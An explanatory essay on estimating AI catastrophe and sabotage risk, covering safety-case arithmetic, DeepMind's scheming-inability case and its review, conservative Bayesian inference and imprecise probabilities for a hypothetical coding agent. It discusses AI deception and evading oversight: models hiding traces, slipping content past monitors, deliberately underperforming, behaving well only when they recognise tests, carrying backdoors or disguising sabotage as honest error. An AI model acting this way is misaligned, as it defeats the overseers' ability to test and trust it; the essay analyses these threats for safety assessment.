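Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that governments should not base decisions on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they distinguish three sources of probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement.

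They also doubt that anyone can check how accurate the judges are. In a forecasting tournament that they discuss, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03 (99.62% / 97%). Favouring them by 20 to 1 would take more than 110 separate questions with the same pair of forecasts and no catastrophe in any of them.

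Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, and they do not infer that the risk is small. In a 2023 blog post, the economist Tyler Cowen drew a more optimistic lesson from similar doubts. He argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He saw extinction as only one distant possibility among many, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

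In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander (2023) replied that complete uncertainty about an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everybody, but this would not make the danger 1%. The hundred items need not be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by adding more harmless aims to the list.

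Estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction from past frequencies also requires judgement, because the result depends on which past events are counted. No major invention has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%, but Alexander counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument that one is better. Alexander's own estimate was 33%.

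His objection to Cowen is sound, but he then uses the principle of indifference himself. He says that one should assign 50% to a statement one is totally uncertain about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". But if "greeblic" means green and bloxors come in ten colours, 10% looks just as natural. Bertrand's paradox undermines this 50% as well as the 1%.

Alexander's reply also does little to rebut Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because they never claimed that uncertainty was reassuring. They and Alexander disagree about what to do without a reliable estimate. The company's managers cannot apply their 1% limit without one. The managers could accept a prior and label it as an opinion, or look for precautions that would make sense whether the probability is 1% or 20%, such as restricting what the agent can access.

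Some of the disagreement may also come from how people report their beliefs. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, observes that one person may report what their model of the world implies, while another first adjusts for the chance that the model is wrong. Somebody who sees almost no way for humanity to survive might therefore put the chance of extinction at either 90% or 50%. He suggests that people who give numbers should explain which they mean, and that the most accurate form might be "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", where Z includes the chance that the question is badly framed. The managers who gave 1% and 20% may agree about the agent but make different allowances for error.

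### How doubt accumulates in an argument

Each step of a safety case can carry a degree of belief, and an assessor can combine them into a figure for the top claim. Barrett and colleagues tried two methods on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. If a claim C needs a side-claim W, which says that the step is valid, and sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ, the product method assumes that they are independent and multiplies:

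P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each part is false:

P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(W)) + (1 − P(S₁)) + … + (1 − P(Sₙ))]

This bound holds whether or not the parts are independent. The two sides are equal if no two parts can be false at once.

In their illustration, the claim is that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. They suppose confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in its three sub-claims. If we treat every side-claim as certain, the sum of doubts gives confidence of at least 30% in the main claim, and the product method gives 43%, which is below half even though confidence in each sub-claim is above half.

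For 95% confidence in the whole, each of seven parts needs 99.3% confidence. Multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts both give this figure, because small doubts rarely coincide. If confidence in each part is only 95%, multiplying gives 70% for the whole, and adding the doubts gives a minimum of 65%. If the same mistake lay behind every doubt, confidence in the whole could be as high as 95%. Without knowing how the doubts are related, an assessor can say only that confidence in the whole is between 65% and 95%.

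The same reasoning applies to the three sub-claims of the company's own safety case. If its managers are 95% sure that the agent's sabotage rate on test tasks is low enough, 90% sure that it behaves the same way at work, and 99% sure that it will receive no more than 1 million tasks, then confidence in the top claim is between 84% and 90%. More testing of the same kind would raise the 95%, but it could not raise confidence in the top claim above 90%.

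In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen methods for such calculations. The inventors had usually supported their methods with an example in which the answer looked sensible, and had rarely tested them against experience. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and got implausible results from every method. They concluded that the methods need much more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

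Formulas for combining confidence can mislead. Suppose a method averages confidence over 100 hazards, with 99% confidence that engineers have controlled each. If the evidence on one hazard proves worthless and its score falls to zero, the average drops only to 98%, even if that hazard could kill hundreds of people. The product method does not hide this gap, but, as with counting goals, its result depends on how the author divides up the argument. An author who habitually assigns 95% to every claim will get 95% for a single claim but about 90% after splitting it in two, although nothing about the system has changed.

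Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, and thought trying was useful mainly because it exposed weak steps in the argument. This is a reasonable use of the arithmetic. If one sub-claim keeps a company's confidence from rising above 90%, the company knows what to work on next, even if it does not trust the 90% figure.

### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

Google DeepMind published a real safety case of this type in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The company sought to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used internally, could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it was misaligned. The argument does not require a prior on misalignment because it is based on the model's capabilities rather than its goals.

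The argument has two main steps:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth (the ability to evade oversight) at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its surroundings that it can use to its advantage).
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If a model needs both stealth and awareness to cause severe harm, showing that it lacks either one is enough. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the awareness. If these judgements are independent, the assessor can be 96% sure that it lacks at least one (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). But a model that deliberately underperformed would undermine both sets of tests, so the judgements may not be independent, and confidence could be as low as 80%. The argument also depends on severe harm requiring both abilities. An assessor who is only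 70% sure of that cannot get more than 70% confidence from the argument, however well the tests go.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined each step of the safety case. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision.

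DeepMind used five tests of stealth. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on two of them, which required it to hide the traces of its actions and to word forbidden content so that an automated monitor would miss it. The reviewers thought these two tests gave real support to the claim. A long strategic task was less informative, because a model might fail it through bad planning. The other two counted weakly against the claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. DeepMind acknowledged that its comparisons with human performance were few and noisy.

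Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Each test also took place in a single session, whereas a deployed model may learn about its surroundings from its instructions, its tools and notes saved from earlier sessions. It could therefore know its situation without being particularly good at working it out.

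For both abilities, the reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the behaviour in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability in a way that mattered at work. They did not quantify this support in the main text because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

Their most serious objection was to the step about what severe harm requires. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need top human-level stealth. The reviewers gave two main counterexamples:

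- On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were around $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

In both accidents, a single change passed through the normal controls without any stealth and did enormous damage. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. By that standard, CrowdStrike is a counterexample but Knight Capital is not. Both accidents were honest mistakes, while DeepMind's text is mostly about deliberate scheming. Still, a saboteur could submit a change that looked like an honest mistake, and would need to get it past review only once.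 The coding company faces this risk because its agent changes software all day.

The reviewers also noted that DeepMind's conclusion might not hold for long. DeepMind expected it to apply to immediate successors within about four months, but developers work hard to improve models' planning and understanding of their surroundings, and these abilities also make scheming easier. Their concern has proved justified, because models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 now so often suspect they are being tested that it would be very hard to argue that the best models lack basic situational awareness.

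### If the argument is wrong

Doubt about a safety argument affects the probability of harm as well as confidence in the argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the relation in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on very small probabilities of very large disasters. Let X be the harmful event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

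where P(X | A) is the probability of harm if the argument is sound. Risk assessments usually report P(X | A), but the person making the decision needs P(X). When P(X | A) is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the argument can easily be much larger, and the second half of the formula then dominates.

One of their examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because of a reaction they had overlooked, involving one form of lithium. The mistake was in the physics behind the calculation, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped.

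Suppose the company's safety case puts the annual chance of sabotage at 0.01%, and the managers allow a 5% chance that the argument is unsound. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of sabotage might be 0.01% even then. Or it might be as high as 50%. The total therefore lies between 0.01% and

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 2.5%

Almost all of the 2.5% comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound, so making the original estimate ten times smaller would hardly change the total. To meet the 1% limit, the managers could check the argument until they were about 98% sure it was sound. Or they could show that the chance of sabotage would be below about 20% even if the argument was unsound, for example by adding safeguards that do not rely on the same reasoning.

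If the argument fails, the managers have to fall back on their prior, which is what they would have believed without it. If the agent is certain to act on its inclination within the year, a prior of 1% gives a total of 0.06%, and a prior of 20% gives just over 1%, which is too high. A commenter on Ngo's post argues that doubting one's own model does little to reduce a pessimistic estimate unless the prior is more reassuring.

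Even a fairly reassuring prior may be too optimistic, because the way an argument fails can itself be evidence of danger. If the safety case was wrong because the agent had deceived its testers, the company should think sabotage much more likely than it did at the start.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

Every calculation so far has assumed that the assessor knows which events to worry about. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the most capable AI presents a problem beyond Knight's. Knight's manufacturer could name the possible outcomes but not give them probabilities, whereas some of the possible outcomes of AI may be ones nobody has thought of. Probability theory offers little help with these, because it assigns numbers to events that someone has already described.

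Safety regulators in other fields rarely face this problem to the same degree. A new drug may damage the liver at a rate its makers don't know, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the unimagined category, while insurance underwriters estimate each scenario's probability and cost. The groups would work independently and repeat the process regularly.

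The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers were asked to estimate the likely losses from a car bomb in Atlanta, given the street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Such detail can lower an estimate as well as raise it, because it may show that a frightening scenario requires a long series of unlikely steps. But the underwriters' probabilities are still judgements, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process cannot remove the underlying ambiguity.

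Suppose the coding company's managers list three ways the agent could commit sabotage, and put their annual chances at 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.2%. These total 0.9%, so the agent meets the 1% limit only if all the unlisted ways together add no more than 0.1%. A workshop then finds a fourth way, with a chance of 0.3%, which raises the total to 1.2%. The agent is no more dangerous than before, but the earlier total was too low because it treated everything missing from the list as impossible. Anthropic avoided that mistake in its August report by including a separate rating for pathways it did not otherwise cover, but its claim that these add little harm is still a judgement about things it has not described.

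The company can roughly estimate how many routes to sabotage it has missed by using a method that ecologists developed to estimate animal populations and software engineers have used to estimate undiscovered faults. Two teams list routes without consulting each other. Suppose one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's routes, which suggests that it finds about half of all routes, so there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain unfound. The estimate assumes that every route is equally easy to think of and that the teams think independently. If both teams start from the same published list of attacks, their answers will overlap more and the estimate of what they have missed will be too low.

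## Reasoning with a set of probabilities

The company's managers can use a range from 1% to 20% as the starting probability that their agent is sabotage-prone, without choosing a single figure. They can look for conclusions that hold for every probability in that range.

### Lower and upper probabilities

A set of probabilities, also called a credal set, contains every probability distribution that an assessor is unwilling to rule out. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the largest. The managers' lower probability that the agent is sabotage-prone is 1%, and their upper probability is 20%. Their lower probability that it is not sabotage-prone is therefore 80%.

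The statistician Peter Walley developed the theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). He interpreted the two numbers as prices. The managers would spend up to $1 on a ticket that pays $100 if the agent is sabotage-prone, and they would sell the ticket for $20 or more. At prices in between they would neither buy nor sell, which the Dutch book argument does not allow. Walley showed that if someone's buying and selling prices are consistent with one another, some set of probabilities will produce them.

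The managers update on evidence by applying Bayes' rule to each probability in the set separately. As before, a clean run on the company's test suite lowers 1% to 0.1% and 20% to 2.4%. A clean run on a second, independent suite with the same 90% detection rate lowers these to 0.01% and 0.25%. If the agent cannot recognise either suite, the whole range is now below the 1% limit, and the choice of prior no longer affects the decision.

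The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of probabilities to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. The range of their answers to any one question leaves out some of what they agree on. In Ellsberg's urn, black and yellow each have an upper probability of 2/3, and these add up to an impossible 4/3. Yet every member puts the chance of black or yellow at exactly 2/3, because members who give black a higher probability give yellow a lower one. A safety case that adds up the upper probabilities of several hazards can overstate the total in the same way.

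Averaging the committee's opinions can also lose information. Suppose two code reviewers check every change. One manager thinks each reviewer misses a third of security holes, another thinks each misses two thirds, and both think the reviewers' mistakes are independent. They put the chance that both reviewers miss a hole at 1/9 and 4/9, which averages to about 28%. But the average chance that a given reviewer misses it is 1/2, so if the mistakes were independent, the chance that both miss it would be 25%. The reviewers' mistakes are therefore correlated under the averaged opinion, although both managers think they are independent.

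### When evidence widens the range

Suppose the supplier sells two versions of its agent, A and B, and an investigation has shown that exactly one contains a backdoor, but not which one. A technician tosses a fair coin to decide which version to install and does not tell the managers which it was. Every member of the managers' set of probabilities now gives exactly a 50% chance that the company is running the version with the backdoor, regardless of the probability it gives to A containing the backdoor.

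The managers then learn that the technician installed A. A probability assignment in their set that gave A a 30% chance of having the backdoor now gives a 30% chance that the backdoor was installed, and one that gave A 90% now gives 90%. If the set included every probability for A, the managers' range has widened from exactly 50% to everything between 0 and 100%. Learning that the technician installed B would have had the same effect. This widening is called dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). It can happen only if the set allows some connection between the evidence and the event.

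The philosopher Roger White argued against sets of probabilities using a puzzle with the same structure. He reasoned that if the managers know that either answer will leave them with a range from 0 to 100%, they should have that range already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two answers lead to different sets, even though the ranges look the same. A member who moves to 30% on learning that it was A would have moved to 70% on learning that it was B. These average to the original 50%, so no individual member is inconsistent.

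This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but dilation is still awkward for decision-making. Free information never makes decisions worse on average for someone with a single probability, and that result does not fully carry over to sets. Dilation also shows that a narrow range need not reflect much evidence. The 50% came from a coin toss, and the managers knew no more about the two versions before learning the result than afterwards.

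### A set that excludes nothing

The managers might feel too ignorant to rule out any probability from 0 to 100% that the agent is sabotage-prone. In that case, no number of clean tests will narrow the range. Each clean test suite divides the odds that the agent is sabotage-prone by ten, so odds of 1,000 to 1 fall to 100 to 1. But the set also includes odds of 10,000 to 1, which fall to 1,000 to 1. Every probability in the range is replaced in this way, so the range stays the same. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

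This didn't trouble Walley, who thought complete ignorance was a trivial state of mind and that nobody should expect a model of it to be useful. Evidence can still change the probabilities in a set that excludes very little. If the managers rule out only probabilities above 99%, four clean suites bring the upper probability just below 1%. If they rule out only those above 99.9%, they need five clean suites to get below 1%.

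Others take the problem more seriously. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, raises it against the view that the set should include every probability compatible with the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of sets avoids the problem. Another suggestion is to discard any probabilities in the set that made the observed evidence extremely unlikely, although someone would have to set the threshold. In a safety case, the assessor therefore has to assert something the tests did not show, and the remaining question is how little they can assert and still reach a conclusion.

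### Conservative Bayesian inference

One option is to assert a complete prior, with a probability for every possible misbehaviour rate. This is risky when the tests have found no failures, because the answer then depends heavily on the prior's shape. A uniform prior, updated on the company's 3 million clean tests, gives only a 3% chance that the rate is at or below the target of 1 in 100 million. Jeffreys's prior gives 19%. Neither prior describes anything the managers know. Zhao and colleagues warn that people often choose priors like these for mathematical convenience, and so add assumptions that nobody can justify.

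In 2011 Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence can support and then finds the least favourable prior that fits those statements. In the simplest version, the assessor asserts a confidence t that the misbehaviour rate is exactly zero and doesn't specify how the remaining 1 − t is spread over higher rates. The aim is to find the lowest confidence, after n clean tests, that the rate is at most some bound b. The calculation has four steps.

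1. An agent with misbehaviour rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent with a rate of zero always passes.
2. For any one prior, let G be the probability that the agent has a rate of b or less and passes every test. Let H be the probability that its rate is above b and it still passes. Bayes' rule gives a confidence of G / (G + H) that the rate is no higher than b.
3. This confidence is lowest when G is as small as possible and H as large as possible. The zero rate contributes t to G whatever happens. Placing any of the remaining probability at or below b would make G larger, so the least favourable prior places all of it above b.
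4. Above b, agents with lower rates are more likely to pass. H is therefore largest when all the remaining probability sits just above b, and it is then (1 − t) × (1 − b)^n.

The result is

confidence that the rate is at most b ≥ t / (t + (1 − t) × (1 − b)^n)

This prior is the worst because, of all unacceptable agents, one that only just misses the target is the hardest to tell from a perfect one. Nothing the assessor has said rules out such an agent, even if the assessor doesn't believe the agent is like this.

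Here is what 3 million clean tests support for three bounds and three starting levels of confidence.

| Bound on the misbehaviour rate | Confidence if t = 30% | Confidence if t = 70% | Confidence if t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% | 76% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 million | 30.6% | 70.6% | 90.3% |

The tests contribute a great deal in the top row. In the bottom row, which is the company's target, 3 million tests raise the managers' confidence only from 70% to 70.6%, so they are relying almost entirely on what they asserted beforehand. They would need about 210 million clean tests to reach 95%. That is fewer than the 300 million from the rule of three, but only because they started 70% sure that the rate was zero. If they had started at 10%, they would need about 510 million.

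The argument therefore depends on where the 70% comes from. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use the same figure for a nuclear reactor's protection system, which may be simple enough to have no faults. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that later proved free of safety faults, then lowering it somewhat to be cautious. The company has no such record for coding agents. A rate of exactly zero is also hard to defend for a language model because it chooses its words partly at random.

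An assessor who doubts that the rate can be zero may assert confidence that it is at or below a very small goal rate. The least favourable prior then places all of that probability at the goal, the highest rate that satisfies the assertion. No amount of testing can support a bound below the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is lower.

Zhao and colleagues applied this version to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that a car was at least as safe as a human driver. A standard calculation, similar to the rule of three, gave 275 million. An assessor who was 90% sure before testing that the car was a hundred times safer than a human needed only 69 million, while one who was 10% sure needed 476 million. Conservative inference can therefore require less testing than the standard method when initial confidence is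 high, which gives developers who want to deploy quickly an incentive to overstate that confidence.

### The chance of a clean year

The managers' limit is on the chance of sabotage in the coming year, which is different from confidence in a bound. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show how to calculate this chance in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They treat each prior that fits the assessor's assertions as a separate inference problem, then find the lowest probability across all these problems that the software will handle its next m tasks without a failure.

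Take the managers' 70% confidence in a rate of zero, 3 million clean tests and a year of 1 million tasks. The least favourable prior no longer puts the other 30% just above the target, because an agent with a rate of 1 in 100 million would probably do no harm within a year. Nor does it put the 30% at a very high rate, because the tests would almost certainly have exposed such an agent. The worst rate lies in between, at about 1 in 3 million. An agent with that rate has a 37% chance of passing all the tests and a 28% chance of committing sabotage during the year. After the clean tests, the probability of having such an agent is

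(0.3 × 0.37) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.37) ≈ 14%

so the annual chance of sabotage could be as high as 14% × 28%, or about 3.9%.

An analyst who reused the earlier prior, with the 30% just above the target, would get 0.3% and conclude that the agent was well below the 1% limit. The true worst case is about thirteen times higher. Salako and Muhammad stress that conservatism depends on the question, the observations and the statistical model. Zhao and colleagues had already warned that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question leads to unjustified optimism. Anyone who calls a prior "conservative" in a safety case should say which claim it is conservative for.

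Asking directly about the coming year also reduces the number of tests needed. About 13 million clean tests would bring the upper probability of sabotage down to 1%, compared with the 210 million needed for 95% confidence in the target rate. The managers need fewer tests because they only have to make the more dangerous rates sufficiently unlikely, not prove that the rate is below 1 in 100 million. If their initial confidence were 30% instead of 70%, they would need about 51 million tests.

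A single act of sabotage in testing would reduce the guaranteed probability of a clean year to zero, even with millions of clean tests. It would prove that the rate is not zero, and the managers have asserted only some confidence that it is. Their set includes priors that put all the remaining probability on agents that misbehave almost every time. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as an accurate reflection of how little the assessor has claimed. This is another case of belief inertia, because the managers had excluded nothing about the rates above zero. To avoid it, an assessor must also assert some confidence that the rate is small but not zero.

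Salako and Muhammad also measured how much more testing this caution requires. With a uniform prior, software needs to handle 4,602 demands without failure to justify a 99% chance of handling the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and allowed any prior that matched them. The requirement rose to 46,861. The extra 42,000 demands make up for removing detail in the uniform prior that an assessor would probably have had no evidence for. As an assessor specifies more and narrower ranges, the two requirements converge.

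### Doubts about independence

The calculations so far assume that the test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for doubt about this assumption. Its model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed by another. The results are independent if this probability equals the ordinary failure rate. If it is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, the system either passes every test or fails every test.

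In the extreme case, a system with a failure rate of p passes all n tests with probability 1 − p, however large n is. For a reactor protection system that just misses its target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, that probability is almost 99.99%, so a clean record of any length is almost no evidence that the system meets its target rather than just missing it.

Suppose the company's managers think there is a 5% chance that the agent's test results are positively correlated. The least favourable prior assigns that 5% to a perfectly correlated agent whose rate is just above the target. The table shows the managers' confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million. The last column replaces their belief that the rate is zero with a belief that it is at most 1 in 1 billion.

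| Clean tests | Independent tests, 70% sure the rate is zero | 5% chance of correlation, 70% sure the rate is zero | 5% chance of correlation, 70% sure the rate is at most 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 70.6% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| 380 million | 99.0% | 92.6% | 89.6% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 93.3% | 84% |
| 3 billion | over 99.9% | 93.3% | 41% |
| 10 billion | over 99.9% | 93.3% | below 0.1% |

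In the middle case, confidence levels off at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.05), or 93.3%. Both a perfect agent and a perfectly correlated one would keep passing, so further tests cannot distinguish them. The managers can reach 95% only if they assign correlation a probability below about 3.7%.

In the last column, passing more tests eventually lowers their confidence. An agent that misbehaves once in a billion tasks has only a 5% chance of passing 3 billion independent tests in a row. Such a long clean record would be surprising even for an agent that meets the goal, whereas a perfectly correlated agent would produce it almost every time. The record is therefore suspicious, and Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary ways it could arise. The tests may all be easy, or the procedure for checking the results may be missing failures.

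A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a bound on the failure rate. In one example, an assessor has seen 100,000 tests without a failure and wants a bound with 99% confidence. The bound is about 1 failure in 21,000 demands if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but 1 in 10 if the assessor gives a 0.35% chance to positive correlation. The assessor in this example assumes that the failure rate is above zero. The difference is much smaller when the software may be free of faults.

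A few failures can help build confidence in a system. If its test results were perfectly correlated, they would be all passes or all failures, so one failure among many passes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then rise towards certainty as clean tests accumulate, although this may take a great many tests. Negative correlation, in which failures tend to be followed by successes, makes almost no difference when the record is clean.

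Near-perfect correlation is plausible for a coding agent, although perfect correlation sounds far-fetched for a reactor. An agent that sabotages only one bank's software would pass every test that did not involve the bank. The company would do more to rule this out by varying the tests and planting known security holes to check its reviewers than by running another 100 million tests of the same kind.

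### Incomplete records and new versions

Test records may also lack important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger, and some records give only the total number of failures, without separating the two types.

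Whether the record gives the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but after one failure it can matter a great deal. Suppose an assessor asserts that the monitor's overall failure rate cannot be below some tiny figure, but does not rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger. If the record shows that the failure was a missed danger, a monitor that never misses one could not have produced it. The assessor's guaranteed confidence then falls to zero, and no later run of successes can restore it. If the record shows only that one failure occurred, the same monitor could have produced it through a needless intervention, and confidence can recover.

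The less informative record thus leads to the more favourable conclusion. When the assessor instead asserted that each type of failure had at least a tiny probability, confidence could recover even when the type was known. But in one case this took about 10 trillion further successes, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignored the types needed. Salako and Muhammad conclude that conservative inference guarantees a worst case only for the evidence and model it is given. For an incomplete record, they propose repeating the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest answer. If the company's log records one incident but not what the agent did, its analysts should do the same.

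Changes to the system create a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues asked how far 69 million miles driven without a death by one version of a car could support a claim about the next version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, all the old miles count and the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch.

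The apparent paradox in that last result arises because the assessor made different assertions about the two versions. The assessor was 90% sure that the old version met its goal, but has said only that the new one is probably no worse. A company whose supplier replaces the agent every few months would therefore benefit from direct evidence about each new version, as well as evidence that it resembles the last.

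### What a model that recognises tests would violate

All these methods assume that an agent misbehaves at the same rate in tests and on real tasks. Even the model of correlated results, which lets failures cluster, assumes a single long-run rate for both. An agent with evaluation awareness can have a rate of zero in tests and a much higher one on real tasks.

The formula can be extended to include this possibility. Let a again be the probability that an unacceptable agent recognises the tests and behaves well throughout. Its chance of passing is then a + (1 − a) × (1 − b)^n, and this replaces (1 − b)^n in the formula. As the number of clean tests grows, the managers' confidence that the agent's rate at work is at most b approaches

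t / (t + (1 − t) × a)

If they cannot rule out any value of a, the least favourable value is 1, and their confidence stays at the 70% they started with. To get above 95%, they need to run enough tests and know that a is below about 12%.

The effect on the chance of sabotage in the coming year is larger. When the agent could not recognise tests, 3 million clean results limited that chance to 3.9%. If the agent can recognise them, the managers' set includes an agent that passes every test and is certain to commit sabotage at work, so the upper probability returns to 30%. Even with unlimited clean tests, *a* would have to be no more than about 2.4% to meet the 1% limit, and the clean tests cannot establish that.

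## Choosing an action when probabilities are imprecise

So far the managers have compared a probability with a fixed limit of 1%. To choose an action when the probability is a range, they also need to know what they could gain or lose from each option. Suppose they can deploy the agent fully, restrict it to less important code, or delay and keep their human programmers. Let q be the probability that the agent is sabotage-prone, and assume that such an agent would do its damage within the year. The tests found no sabotage, but q could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 1% because nobody knew how likely the agent was to recognise that it was being tested. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

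| Option | Payoff if the agent is harmless | Payoff if it is sabotage-prone | Expected value at q = 0.1% | Expected value at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 100 | −20,000 | 79.9 | −101.0 |
| Restricted deployment | 60 | −2,000 | 57.9 | 39.4 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In thousands of dollars, the expected value of full deployment is 100 − 20,100q, and that of restricted deployment is 60 − 2,060q. They are equal when q is 40/18,040, or about 0.22%. Full deployment is best below that point, restricted deployment is best from there up to about 2.9%, and delay is best above 2.9%. Every value in the range meets the managers' 1% limit, which doesn't depend on the size of the loss, but at the top of the range full deployment loses $101,000 on average.

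### Rules that give one answer

Under the maxmin rule, the managers choose the option whose lowest expected value over the range is highest. The lowest values are −101, 39.4 and 0, so the managers restrict the agent. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They weakened one of the usual axioms of rational choice, added a preference for hedging, and proved that anyone who obeys the resulting axioms acts as though they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by the worst one. In this example the worst one is 1% for every option, because no option improves as q rises. The managers therefore act as if they were sure that q was 1%, and the bottom of the range doesn't affect their choice.

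The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving some weight to the best case as well. If w is the weight on the worst case, full deployment scores 79.9 × (1 − w) − 101 × w, and the managers choose it only if w is below about 14%. Each expected value is linear in q, so choosing w amounts to choosing a single value for q, and the evidence determines neither. A weight of 50%, for example, gives the same result as setting q to 0.55%.

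Savage's minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret at a given q is the difference between an option's expected value and that of the best option. The largest regret over the range is 140.4 for full deployment, 22.0 for restriction and 79.9 for delay, so the managers again choose restriction. A weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change its result. Suppose the company could also deploy the agent with no code review at all, for a payoff of 320 or −100,000. The largest regret of this option is about 723, so the rule would not select it. But its high expected value at q = 0.1% raises the largest regret of restriction to 161.7, while that of full deployment stays at 140.4. The managers would now choose full deployment, although they have learned nothing new about the agent.

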